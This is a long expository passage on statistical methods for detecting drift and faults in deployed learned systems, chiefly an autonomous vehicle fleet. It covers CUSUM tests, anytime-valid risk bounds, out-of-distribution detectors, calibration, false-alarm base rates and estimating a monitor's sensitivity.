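| Six or more reports in one week | 6 years | 15 weeks |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 makes false alarms about 17 times rarer but only doubles the delay. This fits a general result in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such tests, that when false alarms are rare, the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between them. According to the survey, a test on the latest observation alone has the best chance of detecting a change the moment it occurs. For the full tenfold rise, the weekly alarm at six is indeed slightly better than the running total, with a 99.4 per cent chance of ringing in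 the first week against 97 per cent.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives a version of the test that updates after every encounter:

C = max(0, previous C + x − k)

k = −log[(1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)] / log[θ₁(1 − θ₀)/(θ₀(1 − θ₁))]

Here x is 1 if there is a report and 0 if not, and θ₀ and θ₁ are the rates of reports per encounter before and after the change. For a doubling from 0.00005 to 0.0001, k is about 0.000072, which adds up to 2.02 over a week's 28,000 encounters. This version also works better over school holidays, because the cars meet no school buses and the total doesn't change. The weekly version would subtract 2 in each holiday week and erase the evidence from term time.

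An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the test to a year of births, looking for babies whose Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, was low. The chart signalled a rise. There were 27 cases that year, ten more than expected from the baseline rate of 0.44 per cent. The paper warns that a signal doesn't necessarily mean worse care and that investigators should begin by checking the data. For a fleet, this would include checking whether the monitor itself had changed.

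### Tests for deployed learned models

Developers also need to monitor learned models for rising error rates, often without knowing what the new rate will be. If they repeat an ordinary statistical test every time data arrives, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show this with simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. When they applied a standard method with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate once, it kept to that rate, but when they checked continuously, it quickly exceeded it.

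Their own test starts with a sample of cases from before deployment and calculates U, an upper bound on the baseline error rate. After each new case, it calculates L, a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. The test raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the developer is prepared to tolerate. The lower bound is valid at every moment at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, however long the monitoring lasts. The CUSUM test has no such guarantee and will eventually ring falsely.

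The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then blurred the images, shifted them or drew zigzags over them. Only the shift consistently reduced accuracy enough to trigger an alarm, although people would arguably judge it the least harmful. The test also detected a simulated drift that grew in steps.

The test needs a lot of data when violations are rare. With the simplest bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss, estimating the baseline to within 0.0005 (roughly half the rise in the school bus example) at 95 per cent confidence takes about six million encounters, which the fleet would need four years to collect. Bounds that account for how little the data varies need far fewer encounters.

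Averaging over the whole period since deployment also delays detection. If the violation rate rises after 50 good weeks, the average takes another 50 weeks to get halfway to the new rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one solution: start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them does, though this makes false alarms inevitable in the long run. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) develop a related method that, on average, detects more harmful changes sooner.

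All of this requires correct verdicts on at least some cases, which for a fleet means people reviewing recordings. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the work by combining a few correct verdicts with many automatic ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

error rate = rate in the automatic verdicts + average correction from the reviewed cases

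Suppose a monitor reports violations in 0.05 per cent of encounters. Reviewers examine a random sample of 10,000 encounters and find 10 violations, where the monitor reported 5. The difference, 0.05 percentage points, is the correction, and adding it to the monitor's rate gives an estimate of 0.1 per cent. If a later software release makes the monitor miss more violations, the correction grows, provided that reviewers keep sampling encounters in which the monitor reported no violation.

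Zhang and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by gradually adding noise to its images, with one correct label for every 15 automatic ones. The true error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the correct labels, raised one at about step 800. Adding automatic labels therefore brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps. A method with no correct labels raised no alarm during the test. The settings allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, which is high for a fleet that checks 60 norms.

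### Margins that shrink before a rule is broken

A car that records margins gets information from every encounter, including those where it keeps the rule. Such margins include robustness values and the distance at which a car stops short of a school bus. Suppose these distances are normally distributed with a mean of 7.4 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a distance below zero means that the car has illegally reached the bus. The car then breaks the rule about once in 10,000 encounters. If the mean falls to 6.2 metres and the standard deviation stays the same, it breaks the rule about once in 1,000.

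One car meets 48 stopped buses in 24 days. If it averages those 48 distances and raises an alarm when the result is below 6.5 metres, it has about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the fall, and gives a false alarm in about one 24-day period in 1,000. In under a month, a single car can therefore detect a change that would take years to show in its violation count. But if all 2,000 cars ran this test separately, there would be about two false alarms every 24 days.

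*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied CUSUM tests to a continuous signal, the errors in a model's predictions of how road users would move. Three versions of the test took an average of 3, 5 and 8 measurements to detect a change, over 10,000 trials each. The fastest version used the most detailed information about the errors. However, these tests detect unfamiliar scenes, which a car may still handle well.

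Margins give early warning only when the same process affects both ordinary encounters and violations. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped for school buses before driving on, so their stopping distances may well have looked normal. A better margin for that fault would be how long a car waits after the bus's signals turn off, counted as negative if it leaves early. But if 999 cars in 1,000 waited as before and one left ten seconds early, the average would fall by only about a hundredth of a second.

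### Baselines that follow the drift

Some monitors update their idea of normal behaviour as they go. *Efficacy of Statistical and Artificial Intelligence-based False Information Cyberattack Detection Models* (2021), which concerns attacks on connected vehicles, updates a running mean with a formula of this kind:

new mean = α × old mean + (1 − α) × latest observation

If a developer uses such a mean as the baseline, slow drift can go undetected because the baseline moves with it. Suppose the average stopping distance falls by 2 centimetres a week for 60 weeks, or 1.2 metres in total. With weekly updates and α = 0.9, the baseline falls too and is never more than about 20 centimetres above the latest value. An alarm that rings at a difference of 50 centimetres would never go off. If the baseline were fixed at 7.4 metres, the alarm would go off after 25 weeks.

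A fixed baseline also triggers alarms for deliberate changes. If the developer makes the cars stop closer to buses, the alarm continues until someone resets the baseline. A sensible compromise is to keep the old baseline alongside the new one and record why it changed, so that a large total change is still visible after a series of small, individually justified resets.

A baseline also needs enough data. Ten weeks at 1.4 reports a week give only 14 reports, and a developer could see that few by chance even if the true rate were 1.8 a week. The weekly alarm, set at six reports, would then go off falsely about once every two years instead of once every six years.

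### Comparing releases on the same situations

Violation rates also change when the traffic does. Surgeons have a similar problem because some patients are much more likely to die than others. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a version of the CUSUM test that accounts for each patient's risk, so a hospital that starts to accept sicker patients doesn't automatically appear to be getting worse. In the paper's model, the probability of death is about 2.5 per cent at a risk score of 0 and about 20 per cent at a score of 30. A fleet could estimate the risk of each bus encounter from factors such as darkness and rain, but the adjustment wouldn't account for any factor left out of the model.

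Running two releases on the same recorded situations avoids this problem because the traffic is identical. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) explains how to do this for a single module. The developer feeds recorded camera images to the new traffic-light detector and compares its output with the old detector's. If the old detector reports a red light and the new one reports green, the difference suggests a fault.

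Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. In an invented example, a developer replays 10,000 difficult bus encounters through both releases. Both releases break the rule in 20 encounters, only the old one breaks it in 2, and only the new one breaks it in 12. If the releases were equally good, the new one would be at fault in 12 or more of those 14 differing encounters about one time in 150. Without pairing, the developer would be comparing 22 violations with 32, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

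Scenes from the same drive tend to be similar, so 12 failures may provide less evidence than 12 independent ones would. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), which compares driving models, allows for this by resampling whole driving logs as well as single scenes to calculate uncertainty.

Developers should compare releases norm by norm as well as overall. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (Wu, 2026) tested changes to a driving planner on 12,146 recorded scenes. The overall scores were the same to three significant digits, although several critical components of the score had worsened. One change seemed to help on the first 512 scenes, but on larger sets the uncertainty range for its effect included zero.

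According to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022), Waymo automatically simulates millions of miles with each new release candidate. Whether replay reveals a fault also depends on its type. An open-loop replay tests the software's response at a single moment in a recording, while a closed-loop replay starts at that moment and simulates what follows. Finding the school bus fault would probably have required closed-loop replay, because the cars yielded before driving on. The simulated bus would also have had to keep its signals on long enough, and a check would have had to flag the pass.

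Once developers know about a fault, they can build a more targeted test. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) generates variations on a known failure that engineers can rerun after each update to find out whether the original cause persists, weakens or disappears. For the school bus fault, these could vary how long the bus stays and where the car stops. The variations are good for detecting the return of an old fault, but an update can also cause a new one that none of them covers.

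## Noticing deviations that no rule describes

If an update makes a car wait four seconds at every green light, a norm check won't detect the change. To notice it, the car would need a method that doesn't depend on a rule.

Researchers have built many detectors of this kind. Each needs a description of what is normal and raises an alarm when something departs from it. Most describe normal inputs or conditions rather than normal driving, so they are better at detecting fog than a slow start at a green light.

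### Five descriptions of normal

Input-novelty detectors treat an input as normal if it resembles the learned component's training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple one for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is at the extremes of the range found in training.

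Other detectors rely on the model's own uncertainty. The simplest rejects outputs that the network gives a low confidence score. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats a scene as normal if their answers are close. Both can fail because neural networks are often highly confident when they are wrong, and separately trained networks can make the same mistake.

A detector can also treat "normal" as "predictable" and compare what the software predicted with what then happened. This might have exposed Waymo's school bus fault. If the new software predicted that stationary buses would pull away, which is only a guess, every bus that stayed put was a prediction error. But road users depart from predictions all the time, so the detector would have had to pick out a persistent error about school buses from thousands of ordinary errors.

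Consistency monitors compare outputs with each other. Aslam and colleagues did this with a camera and a laser scanner, but a monitor can also compare successive outputs of one system. If a pedestrian disappears from the object list for a single frame, or a label flips from "lorry" to "bus" and back, at least one output is probably wrong. This test does not detect steady errors, such as waiting four seconds at every green light.

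Finally, some monitors check the assumptions behind a design, though they can test only those that someone has written down. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. For the runway network, these conditions include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and an angle of no more than 4 degrees to either side. For a car, they might include a maximum speed and no snow.

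Monitors that look ahead also depend on a declared rule. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that combines a drone's motion sensors, photographs and satellite positioning to estimate the chance that it will enter a no-fly zone. The monitor can warn before the drone breaks the rule, but somebody still has to define the zone.

### A detector trained on normal driving

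SelfOracle is an early example of a detector that learns what is normal from driving images. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe how it works:

1. A person drives around simulated tracks in good weather while the simulator records camera images.
2. The developer uses these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code.
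3. For each image, the software calculates the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
4. The software fits a statistical curve, the gamma distribution, to these errors. It sets a threshold that only a chosen share of normal images should exceed, such as 5 per cent.
5. When the car drives itself, the software averages the error over the last few images and raises an alarm if the average passes the threshold.

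The autoencoder has learned to rebuild only sunny scenes, so it tends to rebuild dark or rainy ones badly. For one dataset, the fitted curve gives a 5 per cent threshold of about 1.5 times the average error and a 1 per cent threshold of about 1.7 times.

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle on three driving networks and three tracks, in sunshine and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. To count as a success, an alarm had to come at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. One of the two best autoencoders gave these results:

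| | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes and road departures predicted | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in altered conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False alarms in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77 per cent alongside a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions, but its detailed results give 4.6 per cent. Both false-alarm rates are shares of driving windows that last about three seconds, so at 4.6 per cent a car would raise a false alarm about once a minute on a sunny day. At the stricter threshold, it would raise one every 20 to 30 minutes but miss almost half of the failures.

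SelfOracle also has a version that predicts the next camera image from the preceding ones and compares it with the real image. At the 5 per cent threshold, this version raised no false alarms in normal conditions but predicted only 10 per cent of failures.

The test favoured a novelty detector because the driving networks could complete several laps in sunshine without a crash, so unusual images and failures coincided by design. SelfOracle's warnings were also nearly as good six seconds before a failure as closer to it. Stocco and Calzana suspect this is partly because the darkness and weather effects grew gradually. If so, SelfOracle may have been detecting those effects more than an approaching crash.

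### New scenes and wrong answers

A system can handle a new scene well and a familiar one badly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore separate novelty from error. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A good monitor, they argue, rejects any input that the model answers incorrectly, whether or not the input resembles the training data.

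To find out how much the distinction matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the correct answer about which images were new. They tested it on two types of image-recognition network and 27 collections of unusual images, which made 54 scenarios. In 18 of them, the unusual images showed kinds of object that the network was not trained to recognise. Even in those, the perfect detector usually missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were distorted versions of familiar ones.

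*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a network can misclassify even familiar images, including those it was trained on. One of the networks that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor that learns what is normal from all 50,000 therefore learns to accept some mistakes. When the group removed misclassified images before fitting one monitor, the share of errors it detected rose from 75 to 77 per cent, and the average share of its alarms that were correct did not fall.

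A detector can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting scenes that the model handles correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images, a network's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues tests three kinds of monitor against actual errors. The network was wrong on about 20 per cent of 2,212 simulated images. Besides the novelty detector and a check of the aircraft's position and angle, the group used a monitor of the network's internal features. This monitor records the range of values in the network's last internal layer during correct detections, and rejects a result if the values fall outside that range. Recalculated as shares of the wrong and correct results, the figures are:

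| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Input novelty | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The novelty detector was hardly better than chance, since a monitor that rejected a fifth of all images at random would also have caught about a fifth of the errors, though Dario and colleagues deliberately chose a simple detector. The operating-conditions monitor is meant instead to reject images from outside the agreed conditions, even if the network's output for them is correct.

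The novelty detector caught many more errors on images that the group had corrupted with noise, blur or fog, but often by rejecting nearly everything. In medium fog, it rejected 76 per cent of the wrong results and 79 per cent of the correct ones. It was detecting the fog, and although fog may be a good reason to abandon a landing, it isn't evidence that a particular result is wrong.

The internal-features monitor caught the most errors for each correct result lost. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific version that would discard a result if the network's internal state lacks the meaningful features that its answers normally depend on. This could catch cases where an image looks valid but the network produces a confident output for the wrong reasons.

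### Ordinary inputs, changed decisions

Drift exposes a further weakness in novelty detectors. Such a detector raises an alarm when

s(x) > θ

where x is the input, s(x) is its novelty score and θ is the threshold. The developer derives both s and θ from training data. If a release changes only the planner, s and θ stay the same. The same junctions then produce the same alarms, whatever the car now does at them.

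Stopped school buses with flashing lights were presumably common in Waymo's camera images in August 2025, so a novelty detector running on those images would not have flagged anything when the new software release made the cars drive past them.

A car's actions do affect what its cameras record. If an update made a car drive too close to the kerb, its images would change and the reconstruction error might rise. But a four-second wait at a green light only adds a few seconds of an ordinary view, and a detector that judges single images can't measure how long the light has been green.

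A detector that predicts the next image might do better. If it had learned from the old release's driving, it would predict the view from a car moving off, while the real images would show the view from a stationary car. The developer would have to keep this predictor unchanged after the update, because retraining it on the new release's recordings would make it treat the long wait as normal, just as a moving baseline absorbs slow drift.

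A developer who monitors a model's internal features or confidence has to refit the monitor after a perception update because, as Guérin and colleagues point out, a new network has a different scope and therefore a different ideal monitor. A change in the number of alarms may then come from the monitor rather than from the driving. The retrained network may also make a bad new choice with high confidence.

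Replaying the same recordings through both releases shows which decisions changed, without needing a rule. Reviewers must then judge which changes are for the worse, which is difficult because a release may change thousands of decisions, many of them deliberately or harmlessly. They don't need a written norm for this, but they do need a shared idea of good driving.

### Rules written with pictures

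Developers can also define a required or forbidden scene by example. A pretrained vision network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be close to the lists for similar scenes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a temporal logic whose basic statements are about distances between embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images, and a statement such as "the gripper is empty" counts as true if the current image's embedding is within a distance ε of at least one reference image's embedding. The engineer can combine these statements with operators such as "always" and "until".

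In one of their examples, a robot's gripper must always be empty, and ε is 0.409. Four successive images have these distances from the nearest reference:

| Image | Distance | Margin (ε − distance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

In image 15, the gripper has grasped an object and the monitor reports a violation. The margin was already shrinking over the three earlier images.

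Kapoor and colleagues compared their method with two novelty detectors on simulated robot-arm tasks. The novelty detectors learned only from embeddings of successful runs. The group scored each method by F1, which combines the share of real events that a monitor reports with the share of its reports that are correct, and has a maximum of 1:

| Task | Reference images | Best novelty detector on that task |
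| --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 0.961 | 0.992 |

The averages were 0.817 for the reference images and 0.790 and 0.751 for the two novelty detectors. The reference images' advantage is small, considering that an engineer had to describe the relevant scenes for that method and not for the novelty detectors. For detecting deviations that nobody has described, the 0.790 is more encouraging. However, failures in these tasks tend to be visible in a single image, such as a block in the wrong place, while a car's hesitation at a green light is not.

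On five recorded episodes from real robots, the reference-image method scored 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. It also identified the correct order of stages in four of the five episodes. The recordings were task demonstrations, so the test measured how well the monitor recognised stages, not how well it detected a learned system's mistakes.

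An engineer could supply a car's monitor with pictures of flooded roads and require that the embedding of the view ahead never be close to theirs. This would help with the general duty not to drive into a place the car cannot safely cross. It would work badly if puddles and floods had nearly the same embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar problem when their monitor got the order wrong in an episode whose stages looked alike.

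### Which surprises each method can reach

The methods differ in which of the three kinds of unexpected deviation they can detect:

| Method | Familiar rule, new reason | New situation, general rule | No written rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input novelty | If the reason affects the input, as a dirty lens does | If the scene looks unlike the training data | Only if the conduct alters the input |
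| Model uncertainty | If confidence falls | If confidence falls | Rarely |
| Predicted against observed events | If a bad prediction is the cause | If events depart from the predictions | If a fixed predictor describes the car's earlier driving |
| Disagreement between outputs | If the fault makes outputs conflict | If the sensors respond differently | Only if the outputs come from an old and a new release |
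| Design assumptions | If a listed condition fails | If someone listed the condition | No |
| Reference images | If the references show the breach | If the scene resembles a reference | Only if someone chose references for it |

An ordinary norm check is usually better than any of these for familiar rules. Novelty detectors are most useful in new situations. The last column matters most for the fourth premise, and the best candidates in that column compare the car's conduct with its earlier conduct. None of the experiments above tested a detector for that purpose.

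### Why every detector needs a notion of similarity

Even a better detector could not fill all the remaining gaps, because no detector can learn to recognise every surprise from normal examples alone. This is for much the same reason that no monitor can tell apart Li and colleagues' two runs with the same record. A detector trained on recorded waits at green lights might encounter a wait of 2.8 seconds, which is not among them. This could be a normal wait that the recordings missed, or the first sign of a fault. The detector gives the same verdict either way, so it is wrong in one of the two cases.

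The way out is to assume something about how normal and abnormal cases differ, and this assumption is the detector's notion of similarity.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, made the question mathematical. They assume that a detector trains on normal data and then meets a mixture in which a share α is novel. Its risk is:

R = (1 − α) × (average error on normal data) + α × (average error on novel data)

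Novelty detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more normal examples, approaches the lowest achievable risk for every combination of normal and novel data under consideration.

Whether a system can learn to detect novel inputs depends heavily on which combinations of normal and novel data are considered. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection cannot be learned if every combination is possible. The obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be normal or novel. For example, a camera image of water on a road may look the same whether the water is a shallow puddle or a deep flood.

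Even without overlap, detection can't always be learned. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result is little reassurance in practice. More usefully, they find that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones clearly differ from the normal ones in content and style. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD [out-of-distribution] detection algorithm".

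*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives conditions under which detection is possible. One is that every novel case is more than a known distance τ from every normal one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a novel case, and its false alarms become rarer with more examples. But the number of examples it needs has no fixed limit unless the range of normal cases is bounded. Detection is also possible without such a gap if normal and novel cases don't overlap and the probability density of either changes smoothly.

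Suppose the recorded waits at green lights run from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and τ is 0.9 seconds. The detector rejects a four-second wait because it is 1.5 seconds from the nearest example. It accepts a wait of 2.8 seconds. If faulty waits can be that short, the assumption of a gap is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

The example also works only because someone decided to measure waiting times. A detector that compares pixels measures similarity very differently. In an image of 66 by 200 pixels, the size that Stocco and Calzana's driving networks used, a distant traffic light might cover nine pixels, or less than 0.1 per cent of the image. A change from red to green would barely affect the average error, but a passing cloud might affect it a lot.

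### Incomplete detectors can still be useful

These theorems concern guarantees over whole classes of possible data, and detection may be easier on real data. Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing detectors work reasonably well in practice, plausibly because real data has convenient properties such as a gap between normal and novel cases. A detector may also be worth having even if it misses most novel cases.

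One good use of a detector is to choose recordings for people to review. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 encounters a week, including 10 bad deviations that no rule describes, and reviewers have time to watch 1,000 recordings. A random sample would contain one of these deviations about every ten weeks. If a detector flags 1,000 encounters and catches 20 per cent of the deviations, the reviewers find two a week.

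This works only if deviations are more common among the flagged encounters than elsewhere. By Stocco and Calzana's counts for altered conditions, a window that SelfOracle flagged was about five times as likely as an average window to precede a failure. An image that the runway novelty detector flagged was only slightly more likely than average to contain an error.

The fourth premise requires more than this because it relies on the absence of alarms. In the fleet example, an encounter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bad deviation. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance is still about 1 in 12,400.

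The number of alarms is not a much better sign of drift. If a release caused ten times as many deviations and the detector still caught 20 per cent of them, the weekly count would rise from 1,000 to about 1,017. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 32. The reviewers would notice, because they would find 20 deviations a week instead of two. But if the new deviations occurred in ordinary scenes, a novelty detector would flag them no more often than it flags anything else, and the reviewers would find about three a week.

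## Measuring the accuracy of self-assessment

How much an alarm, or a week without one, reveals depends on how often the monitor is wrong. The fifth premise is that the developer knows the monitor's error rates and that these rates are stable. Both are hard to establish, because real violations are too rare to provide many test cases and each software release can change the data the monitor reads.

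### Past conduct and future success

A person with clear video can usually check a monitor's report that a vehicle ran a red light. If the monitor instead gives the vehicle a 97 per cent chance of getting through the next junction safely, one failure doesn't show that the figure was wrong, since a vehicle with that true chance fails three times in a hundred on average. A developer can only test such predictions by comparing many of them with what happened.

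Predictions are also hard to score when the vehicle acts on them. If it pulls over whenever its predicted chance of success drops below 90 per cent, the developer can't tell how many of those journeys would have failed. To find out, the developer needs a simulator, or test runs in which the vehicle keeps driving after such a prediction.

A vehicle's predictions about its future conduct can help to reveal drift in its past conduct. If it still predicts success at 99 per cent of junctions but now succeeds at only 97 per cent, something has changed that its predictions don't reflect. The developer needs a trustworthy record of the actual successes to notice this.

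### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is the ability to rank bad episodes above good ones. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen bad episode gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and results. For example, a well-calibrated vehicle succeeds in 90 per cent of the episodes to which it gave a 90 per cent chance of success.

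A system can have either without the other. In this invented example, two systems each predict the outcome of 1,000 junctions, and the vehicle fails at 10 of them:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated chance of success before the 990 successes | 99% | 70% |
| Stated chance of success before the 10 failures | 99% | 60% |
| Failures implied by the stated chances | 10 | 301 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in choosing which junctions to review. System B does help, because it ranks every failure below every success, but it overstates the number of failures by a factor of 30.

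Suppose an update raises the number of failures from 10 to 30 but does not change either scoring method. System A still gives every junction 99 per cent, so its output does not change. System B now gives 60 per cent to 30 junctions instead of 10, which reveals the drift even though its probabilities are wrong. A developer can therefore detect drift with a badly calibrated monitor, but needs a well-calibrated one to tell whether the failure rate is still below a safety target.

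Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) fits statistical models of software failures to 51 months of Waymo's public data on disengagements, in which a person takes over the driving or the automated system gives up control. It then improves the forecasts by "recalibration", which adjusts them using the errors in earlier forecasts. The same approach would show a developer that success is almost certain when system B reports 70 per cent. It can't help system A tell junctions apart, and it assumes that the pattern of errors stays the same, which may not hold after a new release.

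### When most alarms are false

Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor flags 95 per cent of violations and 1 per cent of compliant episodes, and that the vehicle commits a violation in one of every 10,000 episodes. In a million episodes, the monitor would flag 95 of the 100 violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 compliant episodes, so only about one alarm in 106 would be real.

With s for sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and v for the true violation rate, the calculation is:

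share of alarms that are real = s·v / (s·v + f·(1 − v))

Perfect sensitivity would barely help, because only one alarm in 101 would then be real. If the developer instead cut the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent, nearly half of the alarms would be real. When violations are rare, whether a single alarm is reliable enough to act on depends mainly on the false-alarm rate.

Test sets with many violations hide this problem. If half of the episodes in a test were violations, 99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be real. That figure depends on the proportion of violations in the test set as well as on the monitor.

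Even when only one alarm in 106 marks a real violation, the alarms are useful for choosing recordings to review. Reviewers who watch only flagged episodes find violations about 94 times as often as reviewers who watch random episodes.

### How much 3,000 quiet encounters show

Suppose a vehicle meets 3,000 stopped school buses and its monitor reports no violation. If the monitor reported violations in 0.1 per cent of encounters on average, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no reports in 3,000 encounters. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the reported rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For n encounters without a report, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

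This is a limit on reports, and the developer wants one on violations. Dividing by the monitor's sensitivity gives:

upper limit on the true rate ≈ 3 / (n × s)

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the true violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2% |
| Unknown | None |

The last row follows because a disconnected monitor would also have produced 3,000 encounters without a report. Even after three million such encounters, a developer who knows nothing about the monitor's sensitivity still has no upper limit.

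If the developer knows the sensitivity only as a range, the cautious choice is the lower end. For a range of 30 to 70 per cent, this gives a limit of about 0.33 per cent. The calculation also assumes that encounters are independent and that the violation rate stayed constant. If the vehicle drifted after encounter 2,900, only the last 100 encounters are evidence about its present behaviour, and they put an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the reported rate.

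### Estimating sensitivity from two lists

A developer can estimate sensitivity by comparing the monitor's reports with violations that someone else recorded. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the monitor finds 30 violations, outside cameras find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the cameras' 20, so its sensitivity is about 60 per cent. If the 30 violations it found are 60 per cent of the total, there were about 50:

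total ≈ 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different violations, so both missed about 12. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

With so few violations, the estimate is rough. Twelve out of 20 is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The lists must also describe incidents in enough detail to match them, and the monitor's reports must be of real violations. If 5 of its 30 reports were false alarms, the estimated total would fall from 50 to about 42.

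The bigger problem is that the estimate assumes the two sources miss violations independently. Bus-mounted cameras share no sensors with the cars they record, but darkness or heavy rain can still cause both to miss violations. Suppose there were really 100 violations, 50 in daylight and 50 in the dark. In daylight the monitor finds 30, the cameras find 20, and 12 are on both lists. In the dark neither finds any. The developer has the same lists as before and still estimates a sensitivity of 60 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

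Weaknesses that the two sources only partly share have a smaller effect in the same direction, because too many violations still appear on both lists. This is a common-cause error in measuring the monitor, in addition to any common-cause errors that affect both the monitor and the driving software. A third source with different weaknesses would help, such as complaints from bus drivers who were there after dark.

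### Five factors in a machine's confidence

We can learn how far to trust a system by counting its errors afterwards or by having it estimate its own limits from the way it makes decisions. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose a framework for the second approach called factorized machine self-confidence. It applies to systems that plan with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations and actions and the probability and value of each result. An outside evaluator sets the standard for competence. The running example is a delivery vehicle in an uncertain environment with an adversary.

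The framework divides confidence into five factors:

- Outcome assessment estimates whether the plan's likely results meet the evaluator's standard. The system simulates its own behaviour and measures by how much the results exceed the standard or fall short of it.
- Solver quality concerns the planning algorithm, which may have to take shortcuts to produce a plan in time. A surrogate model, a stand-in for the full calculation, predicts how well the algorithm will perform on the task.
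- Model quality is whether the system's model of the world, and the data behind it, are valid for the task.
- Alignment quality is whether the goals programmed into the system match what the user wants.
- Past experience covers the system's record on earlier tasks.

The factors can give conflicting results. Suppose a delivery vehicle simulates 1,000 trips and 930 arrive on time, which suggests a high chance of success. If its map wrongly shows a closed bridge as open, many of those simulated trips may cross the bridge, making the outcome assessment too optimistic. The solver may also have found the best possible plan for the wrong map, so only the model quality factor addresses the map error.

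Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality. They tested these in simulations of the delivery task under different settings and report that the indicators behaved as intended. For the other three factors, they discuss the difficulties and suggest ideas. Two of those three, model quality and past experience, matter most for drift. A release that makes the vehicle's model of the world less accurate could still leave the scores for outcome assessment and solver quality high.

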